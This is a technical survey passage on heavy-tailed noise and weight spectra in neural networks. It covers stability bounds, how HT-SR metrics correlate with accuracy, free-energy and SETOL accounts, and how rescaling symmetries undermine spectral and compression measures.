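*Algorithmic stability* measures how much the expected loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. If the change is at most ε, the average generalisation gap is also at most ε. One analysis applies this to linear regression in continuous time with added α-stable noise. With squared loss, the expected loss is infinite for every α below 2, so training is not stable. Training becomes stable if the loss is |error|^p with p below α.

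A model with one weight shows why the effect of α can change direction. If the inputs have mean square s, every target is zero and the noise has unit strength, the weight's distribution settles into an α-stable law with spread (αs)^(−1/α). When s is large, a smaller α reduces the spread. But it also makes extreme values more common, and the average of |w| grows without bound as α falls towards 1. The table gives the effect of a small change in s on that average, relative to the effect at α = 2.

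| α | s = 1 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 | 14 | 0.83 |

For s = 1, heavier tails make training less stable throughout. For s = 1,000, they make it more stable until α falls to a little above 1.2, then less stable. Raj and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the turning point depends on the variance of the data. They also prove matching lower bounds on stability, so the dependence on α is not just a product of a loose upper bound. The result applies only to regression with noise that does not depend on the weights.

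*Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) extends the approach to momentum, in which each step also depends on earlier ones. For quadratic losses, its bound is always worse with momentum than without it, but the reason remains unexplained.

Dupuis and Şimşekli (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation*, study more general losses. They point out that the path-dimension bounds contain information terms that nobody knows how to compute, and that an earlier stability bound grows so fast with the number of weights that it is vacuous for overparametrised networks. Their own bound holds with high probability over the training data and has the form

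average gap over the noise ≲ √( (K_{α,d} / (nσ₁^α)) · ∫ E‖∇F̂‖² dt ),

where σ₁ is the strength of the stable noise, ∇F̂ is the gradient of the training loss, and K_{α,d} depends on α and the number of weights d. The integral runs over the whole of training, so large gradients and long training loosen the bound. Stronger noise tightens it, all else being equal, because it hides more of what the weights would otherwise reveal about the data.

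The tail index α again affects the bound through both 1/σ₁^α and K_{α,d}. With σ₁ = 0.01, reducing α from 2 to 1.5 lowers 1/σ₁^α from 10,000 to 1,000, but it also changes K_{α,d}. Dupuis and Şimşekli find that heavier tails lower the bound in one regime and raise it in another.

In a more recent analysis of SGD, heavier tails only make the guarantee worse. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) describes the tail of the gradient noise by a parameter β above 1, with smaller values for heavier tails. Its bound contains the factor

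exp(2 (ln(T/δ))^(1/β)),

where T is the number of steps and δ the probability of failure. For a million steps and δ = 10%, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 2 and 350,000 at β = 1.5. Another term is proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so the guarantee also weakens as networks grow.

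## Do heavier-tailed spectra go with better test performance?

According to HT-SR, networks whose weight matrices have heavier-tailed spectra do better on new data, at least until the spectral exponent a falls to 2. One can check this on trained networks without any theory of compression. A smaller a means a heavier tail, so if the claim holds, a should correlate negatively with test accuracy. The evidence is mixed, and some of the best-known support comes from measures of how large the weights are rather than how heavy the tail is.

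### Measures of size and measures of shape

Doubling every weight in a matrix quadruples its eigenvalues and its squared Frobenius norm. That norm and the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, therefore measure size, while the exponent a and the stable rank, which don't change, measure shape. Researchers also use measures that combine size and shape, such as *weighted alpha*, which is a · log λ_max.

In 2021 Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested such measures on hundreds of pre-trained networks. Wilson and colleagues, summarising the results, list the norm, λ_max and two mixed measures, but not the exponent a on its own, as strong predictors of the accuracy of vision models within a family of architectures.

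Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison for three families with the weights from the 2021 study, and for more families with the weights available in the torchvision library in May 2026. The table gives rank correlations with top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

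| Networks | Squared norm | Weighted alpha | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 2021 study | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet, 2021 study | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| VGG, 2021 study | −0.90 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| These three families pooled | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet, May 2026 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| ResNet, May 2026 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| VGG, May 2026 | −0.90 | −0.93 | 0.14 |
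| Eight families pooled, May 2026 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The eight pooled families include neither vision transformers nor networks that use dropout, such as VGG. Dropout switches off random units during training.

With the older weights, smaller norms went with higher accuracy in every family. The exponent was related to accuracy as HT-SR predicts only among the ResNets. Among the VGG networks, the ranking by exponent was almost exactly the reverse of the predicted one. In both pooled sets, the more accurate networks tended to have lighter tails.

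With the newer weights, the relation between norm and accuracy weakened among the DenseNets and changed sign among the ResNets. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers may have over-regularised these weights by tuning them so finely. If so, the norm tracked accuracy in 2021 partly because of how developers trained networks at the time.

Many of the families also have too few models for a correlation to be informative. There are only two Wide ResNets in torchvision, so any rank correlation between two measures is 1 or −1. With four DenseNets, two unrelated measures give the same ranking one time in 24.

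Yang and colleagues did a similar study of language models in 2023. According to Wilson and colleagues, the relation between norm and quality in those models was the opposite of the one in vision models.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

Suppose that three shallow networks have exponents of 2, 3 and 4 and accuracies of 70%, 68% and 66%, while three deep ones have exponents of 4, 5 and 6 and accuracies of 90%, 88% and 86%. Within each group, accuracy falls as the exponent rises, but across all six networks it tends to rise with the exponent, because the deep networks have both larger exponents and higher accuracies. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

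Martin and Mahoney reported a case of Simpson's paradox in a 2021 post-mortem on a deep learning contest, where trends among the pooled models reversed within groups. They concluded that measures of size and shape have complementary roles.

Comparing networks with the same architecture tests more directly whether a heavier tail would improve a given network, but the results are not conclusive because the networks can still differ in their training settings.

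### Test accuracy and the generalisation gap

The compression argument is about the generalisation gap, but the correlations above involve test accuracy. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, report both. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a dataset of 58,310 examples with 180 numerical features each. The networks differed in depth, width, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on the squared norm of the weights). All were trained with a batch size of 32.

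| Rank correlation | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank and test accuracy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Stable rank and generalisation gap | 0.49 | 0.16 |

A low stable rank means a few directions dominate the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, networks with a lower stable rank had smaller generalisation gaps, as the compression argument predicts, but they also had worse test accuracy, contrary to HT-SR. On Volkert, they again had worse test accuracy, but the correlation between stable rank and the gap was too weak to distinguish from chance. A mixed measure, the logarithm of the sum of λ^a over the eigenvalues, correlated with test accuracy at −0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on Volkert.

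Width may explain much of this. Larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank, and Preen and Smith think that in their experiments the measure mainly reflects a network's capacity. The smaller gaps on CIFAR-10 also don't necessarily mean better test performance. The gap rose with training accuracy (a correlation of 0.62) and was only weakly related to test accuracy, so many networks with small gaps had fitted the training data less well.

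### Making the tail heavier on purpose

Changing the tail while keeping the other training settings fixed is a stronger test of cause and effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* by adding a penalty to the training loss. They used weighted alpha, the stable rank, and two penalties based on assumptions about the eigenvalues. One assumes that the larger half follow a power law, and the other assumes that the largest follows a Fréchet distribution, which describes extremes of heavy-tailed data. To avoid too much regularisation, some versions apply the penalty only early in training or only while the tail is lighter than a set level.

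The table gives test accuracies for a network with three hidden layers and for ResNet18, an image classifier. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Penalty | Three hidden layers, KMNIST | Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
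| Stable rank | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |
| Power-law prior | 89.58% | 55.44% | 92.85% |
| Fréchet prior | 89.64% | 55.45% | 93.07% |

Every heavy-tailed penalty did better than no penalty, but the best of the four beat ordinary weight decay by only 0.20, 0.26 and 0.04 percentage points. The 0.04-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either method's result, and picking the best of four methods biases the comparison in favour of the heavy-tailed penalties.

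Not all of these penalties isolate the tail. Weighted alpha can fall because λ_max shrinks, even if the shape of the spectrum stays the same. If λ_max is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the penalty favours a larger alpha, meaning a lighter tail. The stable rank isolates the shape better because rescaling the weights does not affect it. Penalising it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points over no penalty. This is some evidence that concentrating the spectrum can help, although weight decay, which does not target the shape, did almost as well.

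Martin and Hinrichs mention other methods based on HT-SR that use the exponent to set a separate learning rate for each layer. Better test performance from such a method would not isolate the effect of the tail either, because better learning rates can help for other reasons.

### Heavier tails and higher loss

Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, changed the spectra of language models much more, as a side effect of replacing layer normalisation (LayerNorm) with Dynamic Tanh (DyT). Most language models use LayerNorm to rescale the signals between layers to a standard size. DyT instead applies the function tanh(sx), which squeezes each signal x into the range from −1 to 1, with s learned during training.

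Verma trained both versions with the same optimiser settings and measured validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. The table shows how replacing LayerNorm with DyT changed the average exponent and the loss.

| Weights in the model | a, 1 million tokens | Loss, 1 million tokens | a, 118 million tokens | Loss, 118 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 5.37 → 3.14 | −27.3% | 4.18 → 2.76 | +18.8% |
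| 124 million | 5.42 → 3.77 | −9.6% | 4.27 → 3.25 | +12.8% |
| 354 million | 5.06 → 4.30 | +4.3% | 4.14 → 3.71 | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.29 → 5.66 | +2.1% | 5.24 → 4.59 | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | 6.02 → 6.05 | +1.7% | 5.44 → 4.04 | +27.9% |

DyT lowered the average exponent in nine of the ten cases but improved the loss in only two of them. The clearest counterexample is the largest model trained on 118 million tokens. With DyT, 92.2% of its layers had an exponent below 6, which Verma counts as the power-law range, compared with 63.6% with LayerNorm. Yet its validation loss was 27.9% higher with DyT. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 0.40% with DyT and 3.27% with LayerNorm.

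Verma attributes the pattern to the limit DyT puts on the signals. With LayerNorm, the smallest model memorised the million tokens, reaching a training loss of 0.12 with a gap of 9.22 between validation and training loss. With DyT, the training loss was 2.47 and the gap 4.31. About half of the signals in the DyT model were at the flat ends of the tanh curve, where different large inputs give nearly the same output. With 118 million tokens there was little overfitting to prevent, so the limit mostly slowed learning.

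Taken alone, the LayerNorm models seem to confirm HT-SR. At every size, the model trained on more data had the smaller exponent. The 64-million-weight model had a loss of 3.63 when trained on 118 million tokens and 9.38 when trained on one million. But a smaller exponent no longer went with lower loss when something other than successful learning had reduced the exponent.

The exponents come from only one training run per setting. The 27.9% increase comes from three runs and falls just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.078). Training used at most 1.84 unique tokens per weight, while the most efficient ratio is about 20, so longer training on more text might change the comparison.

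### A late collapse of test accuracy

One experiment seems to support HT-SR's link between an exponent below 2 and over-fitting. Prakash and Martin trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on only 1,000 handwritten digits. They used no weight decay and continued for ten million steps, long after the network had fitted every training example.

| Training steps | Average a | Test accuracy |
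|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.0 | Still low |
| 1 million | 2.9 | At its peak |
| 10 million | 1.1 | About 50% |

Training accuracy stayed at 100%, so the final generalisation gap was about 50 percentage points. Such a large gap fits poorly with the compression argument, because singular value truncation works best on a spectrum with an exponent this low.

The timing makes it less likely that the exponent caused the collapse. Prakash and Martin call the exponent an early warning, but they state that it fell below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped. Their main signal is *correlation traps*, large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling the matrix's entries. Neither hidden layer had any when test accuracy peaked. By the end of training, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the first layer had only two, and test accuracy fell much less.

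In a small transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy also collapsed, but the exponent a rose instead of falling. It was close to 2 at peak accuracy and had risen to 3.1 in one layer after the collapse, so the same kind of failure can raise or lower a. Prakash and Martin attribute the rise to correlation traps, which shrink the tail and distort the fit.

They also found unusually many layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways. They offer no test results to support this, and concede that some very well-trained models have layers with exponents far above 2.

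### A common cause in training

When Martin and Mahoney trained a miniature AlexNet with smaller batches, its spectra became heavier-tailed and its test accuracy rose. They attribute the improvement to the self-regularisation that the heavy tails reflect. But smaller batches also raise η/b, and the extra noise could have two separate effects: producing heavier tails and leading training to flatter minima that generalise better. The heavier tails would then be a by-product of good training settings, and changing them alone would not improve test accuracy.

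On that reading, making the tail heavier at fixed η and b should leave test performance unchanged. Experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Verma come close to testing this. Xiao and colleagues found small gains, hardly larger than those from weight decay, while Verma mostly found losses. Both results are easier to explain by a common cause than by a general benefit of heavy tails, although each method also changed more than the tail.

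The amount of training data can also link heavier tails to lower loss, so noise cannot be the only common cause. For each model size, Verma used the same learning rate and batch size for both amounts of text, but the LayerNorm models had smaller exponents when trained on more text. Published models differ in their data, training length and regularisation as well as in η/b, so it is hard to attribute a correlation among them to any one of these.

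### An explanation from Bayesian free energy

Wilson and colleagues explain the link between spectra and quality without appealing to compression. They split a network into its features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) and a final weight matrix W that turns the features into predictions. They then consider how probable the correct training outputs would be if the features were fixed and the entries of W were random Gaussian numbers. The negative logarithm of this probability is the *Bayesian free energy*, which is lower when the features suit the task better.

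The derivation has three steps.

1. Write the training outputs as Y = ΦW + noise, where each row of Φ holds the features of one example. Averaging over W makes Y Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on ΦΦᵀ.
2. Assume that the network fits Y exactly and does so with the smallest possible W. One can then replace Φ in the formula by an expression in W and Y.
3. Let the noise go to zero and drop the terms that are the same for all networks trained on the same data.

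What remains is

F(W) = (c/2m) · tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/c),

where m is the number of outputs and c is a regularisation constant, larger if one expects smaller weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant is their product, so F depends only on the spectrum. The first term penalises large eigenvalues. The second penalises small ones, which correspond to features so flexible that they could have produced many other outputs equally well.

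For each vision model, Wilson and colleagues chose the c that minimises F. The formula then becomes

F = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

The second part is positive unless all the eigenvalues are equal, in which case it is zero. For eigenvalues of 45 and 5, the arithmetic mean is 25 and the geometric mean is 15, so the second part is 0.26. A direct calculation for larger matrices gives the following values.

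| Spectrum | ½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Pure power law, a = 4 | 0.04 |
| Pure power law, a = 3 | 0.10 |
| Pure power law, a = 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Pure power law, a = 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Random matrix with four times as many rows as columns | 0.07 |
| Random square matrix | 0.50 |

Among pure power laws, a heavier tail raises the free energy, and higher is worse. Eigenvalues close to zero also raise it, so the random square matrix scores badly even though it has no heavy tail.

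Across the eight families of vision models, the correlation between F and accuracy was −0.71, so the more accurate networks tended to have more even spectra in their final layers. The correlation of 0.58 between a and accuracy in the same set agrees with this. Even spectra are the hardest to compress by truncation.

The rank correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models tested on LAMBADA, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. With only six models, two unrelated measures would give correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. Wilson and colleagues concede that the version of the formula they used does not strictly allow comparisons between models of different widths, as these are. The derivation also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, which large language models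 often do not do.

### What "optimal heaviness" measures

To bring in heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that spectra follow the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Here κ is again the repulsion between eigenvalues, not the kept fraction, and β sets where the exponential cut-off begins. They define the heaviness as h = κ/β. If κ is fixed and the eigenvalues reach down to zero, the free energy has a single minimum at

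h* = 2γ/c,

where γ is the number of columns of W divided by the number of rows.

Despite its name, this heaviness measures the size of the eigenvalues. The mean eigenvalue is h/(2γ) under the same theory, so the optimum is where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c. Changing β while κ stays fixed multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the shape of the spectrum and the relative compression error don't change.

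The shape depends on κ. Once h is at its optimum, raising κ lowers the free energy and brings the spectrum closer to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has no heavy tail. Wilson and colleagues point out that trained networks can rarely reach this distribution, because it is the spectrum of random initial weights, which generally do not fit the data. Among networks that do fit, the free energy is lowest for those with spectra closest to the random one. On this account, learning the task produces a heavy tail, and a tail heavier than the task requires is a disadvantage. In the Pythia models, h stayed close to its optimum during training while κ rose and the test loss fell.

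In ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, κ hardly changed and h fell steadily. The test error was lowest when h reached h*, and the free energy correlated with the test loss at above 0.9. However, the choice of c guarantees much of this agreement. Wilson and colleagues set 1/c to the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error, so h must equal h* at that epoch. For a spectrum of fixed shape with mean eigenvalue s, the free energy varies as ½(cs − ln s), which is lowest at s = 1/c. Because s falls steadily during training, the free energy must fall until the chosen epoch and rise afterwards.

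When they instead calculated c at each epoch from the current weights, the correlation for these networks was very poor. They list having to choose c after the fact as a limitation, since one cannot yet use h to decide when to stop training.

The method also failed for two groups of vision models. For networks with dropout before the final layer, the pooled correlation between free energy and accuracy was 0.00, and among the VGG networks it was 0.81, which has the wrong sign. For vision transformers the pooled correlation was 0.14. Wilson and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final layer and that splitting a vision transformer into features and a final matrix may be too crude. The exponent a did no better, with pooled correlations of −0.08 for the dropout networks and 0.77 for the vision transformers.

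### SETOL and the exponent 2

Martin and Hinrichs explain the link using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large systems from the interactions of their parts. They start from older student–teacher models, in which one network learns to imitate another, and extend the overlap between student and teacher from lists of weights to whole matrices. This gives a formula for a layer's quality, meaning its contribution to the network's performance on new data. The theory is semi-empirical because the spectrum in the formula is measured from a real layer, not derived from the training process.

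The renormalisation group, a method physicists use to simplify systems by averaging out their less important parts, gives a second condition for an ideal layer, separate from a = 2. Here it averages out the layer's weakly correlated directions and keeps the strongly correlated ones. Martin and Hinrichs found that the two conditions agreed closely in a small three-layer network and in large modern ones. Since both come from the same spectrum, their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of test error would be.

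SETOL keeps only the strongly correlated directions, which resembles low-rank approximation, but it does not count the bits needed to describe a network. It concerns typical behaviour, whereas a compression bound limits the error for any data distribution. SETOL also differs from the free-energy account on which spectrum is best. Its ideal exponent is 2, but if c is tuned to each matrix, the free energy of a pure power law grows without limit as the exponent a falls towards 2.

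## The same function with different weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so they make the same predictions on all data and have the same generalisation gap. A property that differs between them, such as a heavy tail, therefore cannot determine the gap by itself.

### Rescaling the hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is the ReLU function. Since φ(dz) = dφ(z) for every d > 0, we can multiply all the weights entering hidden unit i by dᵢ and divide all the weights leaving it by dᵢ:

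W₂ φ(W₁x) = (W₂D⁻¹) φ(DW₁x),

where D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ. If a unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input, the bias needs the same factor dᵢ, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) sets out. The next table shows a network with two hidden units before and after rescaling with d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (10, 10) and (0.1, −0.1) |
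| Rows of the second matrix | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10) |
| Singular values of each matrix | 1.41 and 1.41 | 14.1 and 0.141 |
| Stable rank of each matrix | 2 | 1.0001 |
| Relative error, keeping 2 of 4 entries | 71% | 1% |
| Relative error, keeping 1 of 2 singular values | 71% | 1% |

The two networks give the same output for every input; for example, both turn (1, 0) into (2, 0). Compressing the second makes its output zero for every input, even though it looks far more compressible by the usual measures. Magnitude pruning and truncation both keep only the first unit's incoming weights and only the second unit's outgoing weights, so no signal gets through. The layer-by-layer limit on output changes still holds, but it is weak because rescaling raised the product of the two Frobenius norms from 4 to 200. With an error of 1% in each layer, the limit allows the output to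 change by four times the input's length.

The same method can produce any power law. Let W₁ and W₂ be random 1,000 × 1,000 rotation matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, and draw the dᵢ so that

P(dᵢ > t) = P(1/dᵢ > t) = ½t^(−2) for t ≥ 1.

The singular values of DW₁ are the dᵢ, and those of W₂D⁻¹ are their reciprocals. Both matrices now have entries with α = 2 and a spectrum with a = 2, which is the ideal value according to HT-SR. The top tenth of the singular values typically holds about 70% of the squared norm, up from 10% before the rescaling. Any other exponent above 1 can be obtained by changing the distribution of the dᵢ. Truncating both layers to the top tenth of their singular values again gives a network that always outputs zero, because the units with the largest dᵢ have the smallest outgoing weights.

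In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem on a trained ResNet-18. When they randomly rescaled its units, magnitude pruning removed different weights and test accuracy fell sharply. They propose scoring each weight by multiplying the weights along each input-to-output path that contains it, then adding up the absolute values of these products. In the two-unit example, every first-layer weight lies on two paths whose products have absolute value 1, so its score is 2 both before and after rescaling. For any input whose entries lie between −1 and 1, pruning changes the outputs by at most the sum of the removed weights' scores.

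### Queries and keys in a transformer

Transformers have an even larger freedom of this kind. Their attention layers decide how much token i should draw on token j by computing a score from two matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K:

score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K therefore leaves every score unchanged, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the same change can be extended to biases. If the rows of W_Q are linearly independent, we can choose A to give AW_Q any non-zero singular values. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), each attention head's value and output matrices can also be changed in this way without affecting the head's output.

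Some designs restrict the choice of A. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that they must therefore also share one A. Many language models also mark a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that A must then commute with these rotations, which leaves only one free angle per pair if A is a rotation. Rotations don't change singular values, but A may also stretch each pair by its own factor. A head with 128 coordinates therefore still has 64 free scales, enough to change its tail considerably.

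### Which measures survive

The measures used in the argument differ in which of these changes affect them.

| Measure | Scaling whole layers | Scaling single units |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, largest eigenvalue, weighted alpha | Changes | Changes |
| Weights removed by magnitude pruning, whole network at once | Changes | Changes |
| Weights removed by magnitude pruning, layer by layer | Same | Changes |
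| Spectral exponent a, entry tail index α, stable rank | Same | Changes |
| Path scores | Same | Same |
| (γ, S)-compressibility | Same | Same |
| Shortest description of the function | Same | Same |

Changing the weights without changing the function doesn't affect the last two measures, because they depend only on what the network computes. However, no general method can find the shortest description of a function, so in practice a bound uses whatever description someone has found.

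### The earlier objection to flat minima

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used whole-layer scaling to argue against the idea that flat minima generalise better. Suppose a ReLU network computes w₂φ(w₁x) and its only training example is x = 1 with target 1. The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero whenever w₁ and w₂ are positive and w₁w₂ = 1. The largest curvature at such a point is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both. Dinh and colleagues proved that this scaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp.

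*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) replies that scaling whole layers cannot change the ratio between two curvatures within one layer. Whole-layer scaling also leaves the exponent a unchanged, for a similar reason, but neither argument holds when single units are scaled.

### The case against data-free metrics

Mason-Williams and colleagues apply the strategy of Dinh and colleagues to HT-SR, which they call "data-free" because it judges networks from their weights alone. Their only theorem is that scaling whole layers can make every measure they list except alpha, including the norms and weighted alpha, arbitrarily large or small in a layer without changing the function. They add that averaging over the layers makes no difference. This is wrong for the logarithm of a norm, because it rises in one layer by as much as it falls in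 the other, so the average stays the same.

They tested a with experiments instead of unit scaling. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on handwritten digits. Average test accuracy was 96.8%, and the average exponent of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, within HT-SR's good range. They then reset one layer at a time, either to its own starting values (re-initialising) or to new random values from the same distribution (re-randomising). The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

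| Layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Re-initialising layers 3 to 5 hardly affected accuracy but often raised the exponent a far above 6. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, but the exponents were similar to those after re-initialising. Some were in the good range, as were the exponents of about 17% of 10,000 untrained layers of the same size.

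The result of the second comparison was almost inevitable, because starting values and fresh random values come from the same distribution, so any property of a single matrix is the same on average for both. They differ in how the layer fits with the others. Accuracy improved when Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the fresh values the signs of the starting values.

A defender of HT-SR could also accept the first result, because a high exponent is supposed to mean that a layer has learned little, and that is true of a layer holding only its starting values. The experiment still shows that a network can work well with such a layer, and that the exponent does not measure how much the network depends on that layer. The function is also not exactly the same after a reset, since re-initialising layer 4 raised the test loss by 0.32, although about 97% of the predictions did not change.

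Larger models gave similar results. In a vision transformer with 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, re-randomising one of the layers that produce queries, keys and values reduced accuracy to 77.8% on average, and the exponents of these layers averaged 18. In a ResNet34, re-randomising the first convolution of a block reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 2.5% on average. Across all layers, the rank correlation between the exponent and accuracy after re-randomising was 0.01 for the ResNet34, −0.04 for the vision transformer and −0.13 for the language model GPT2-Large.

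### Training with a chosen spectrum

Another set of experiments tests more directly whether heavy tails cause good performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain their directions. They fixed Σ to give every layer an exponent in a chosen range and trained only the directions. Networks with exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all performed about equally well on handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of 90.2% in the last group. Ordinary training did better, which the researchers attribute to how strongly fixing Σ restricts the network.

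They also started networks with all singular values equal to 1 and varied which parts they trained.

| Trained parts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% |
| Directions only | 95.5% |
| Both | 97.5% |

When only the directions were trained, the spectrum stayed flat, which is the worst case for truncation. When both were trained, the average exponent ended at 34.5, far outside the good range. A network can therefore learn this task without a heavy-tailed spectrum. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, however, and a harder task might depend more on the spectrum.

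Networks whose starting spectrum had a higher exponent generally ended training with a higher one, so the familiar range of 2 to 6 may partly reflect the usual choice of starting weights. Networks that started with exponents between 1 and 3 failed to learn.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also question whether the exponent describes these spectra. They pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 small networks and found that a lognormal fitted every layer significantly better than a power law. In five larger models, most comparisons were inconclusive, and the power law did not fit significantly better in any layer.

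### Why training does not reach every rescaling

One reply to the rescaling objection is that training never produces most of the equivalent networks. Let u be the list of weights entering a hidden unit and v the list of those leaving it. Multiplying u by d and dividing v by d leaves the loss L unchanged, so its derivative with respect to d is zero. At d = 1 this gives

u · ∇ᵤL − v · ∇ᵥL = 0.

In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u changes at the rate −∇ᵤL and v at the rate −∇ᵥL. Therefore

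d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2u · ∇ᵤL + 2v · ∇ᵥL = 0.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that, for every hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights. Each rescaling of a unit gives a different value of this difference. With standard starting weights and layers of width 1,000, both squared norms are about 2 and typically differ by about 0.1. In the rescaled two-unit network, the difference for the first unit is almost 200, so gradient flow could not reach that network from standard starting weights.

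Weight decay goes further and shrinks the difference between ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² towards zero, as e^(−2ct) if the penalty is c/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In a balanced unit, ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² both equal ‖u‖‖v‖, which rescaling cannot change. A unit with large incoming weights then also has large outgoing ones, so pruning either layer tends to remove the same units. Consistent with this, Gonon and colleagues found that, without artificial rescaling, magnitude pruning of ResNet-18 gave the same final accuracy as pruning by path scores at every level tested from 10% to 80%. However, they retrained the networks after pruning, which could hide differences.

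Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation law. For a network with two weights, one step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by

1 − η²g²,

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁w₂. Unless the steps are very large, this also moves the weights towards balance, in agreement with *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), which describes the effect as systematically flattening.

The training method matters more. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives a different balance law for mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient flow. The proof for gradient flow also does not cover Adam. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that the gradient flow law also requires φ(dz) = dφ(z), but the rescaling objection fails without that property too.

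For queries and keys, the same reasoning shows that gradient flow conserves the matrix W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ. If this matrix is zero, W_Q and W_K have the same singular values, and the product W_QᵀW_K determines those values.

The balance reply preserves comparisons between networks trained in the same way, and theorems about the weights that SGD reaches. But it narrows the claim, because a heavy tail is then informative only together with the training method that produced it. It also doesn't address the experiments with fixed spectra, where training itself led to similar accuracy at very different exponents.

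### One compressible version is enough

The other reply is that the compression bound limits a function's error through the length of a description. Equivalent networks have the same error, so if any one of them has a short description, the guarantee covers them all. One can look for the version with the shortest description after training without adding to its length, because the description doesn't need to record how to get back to the original weights.

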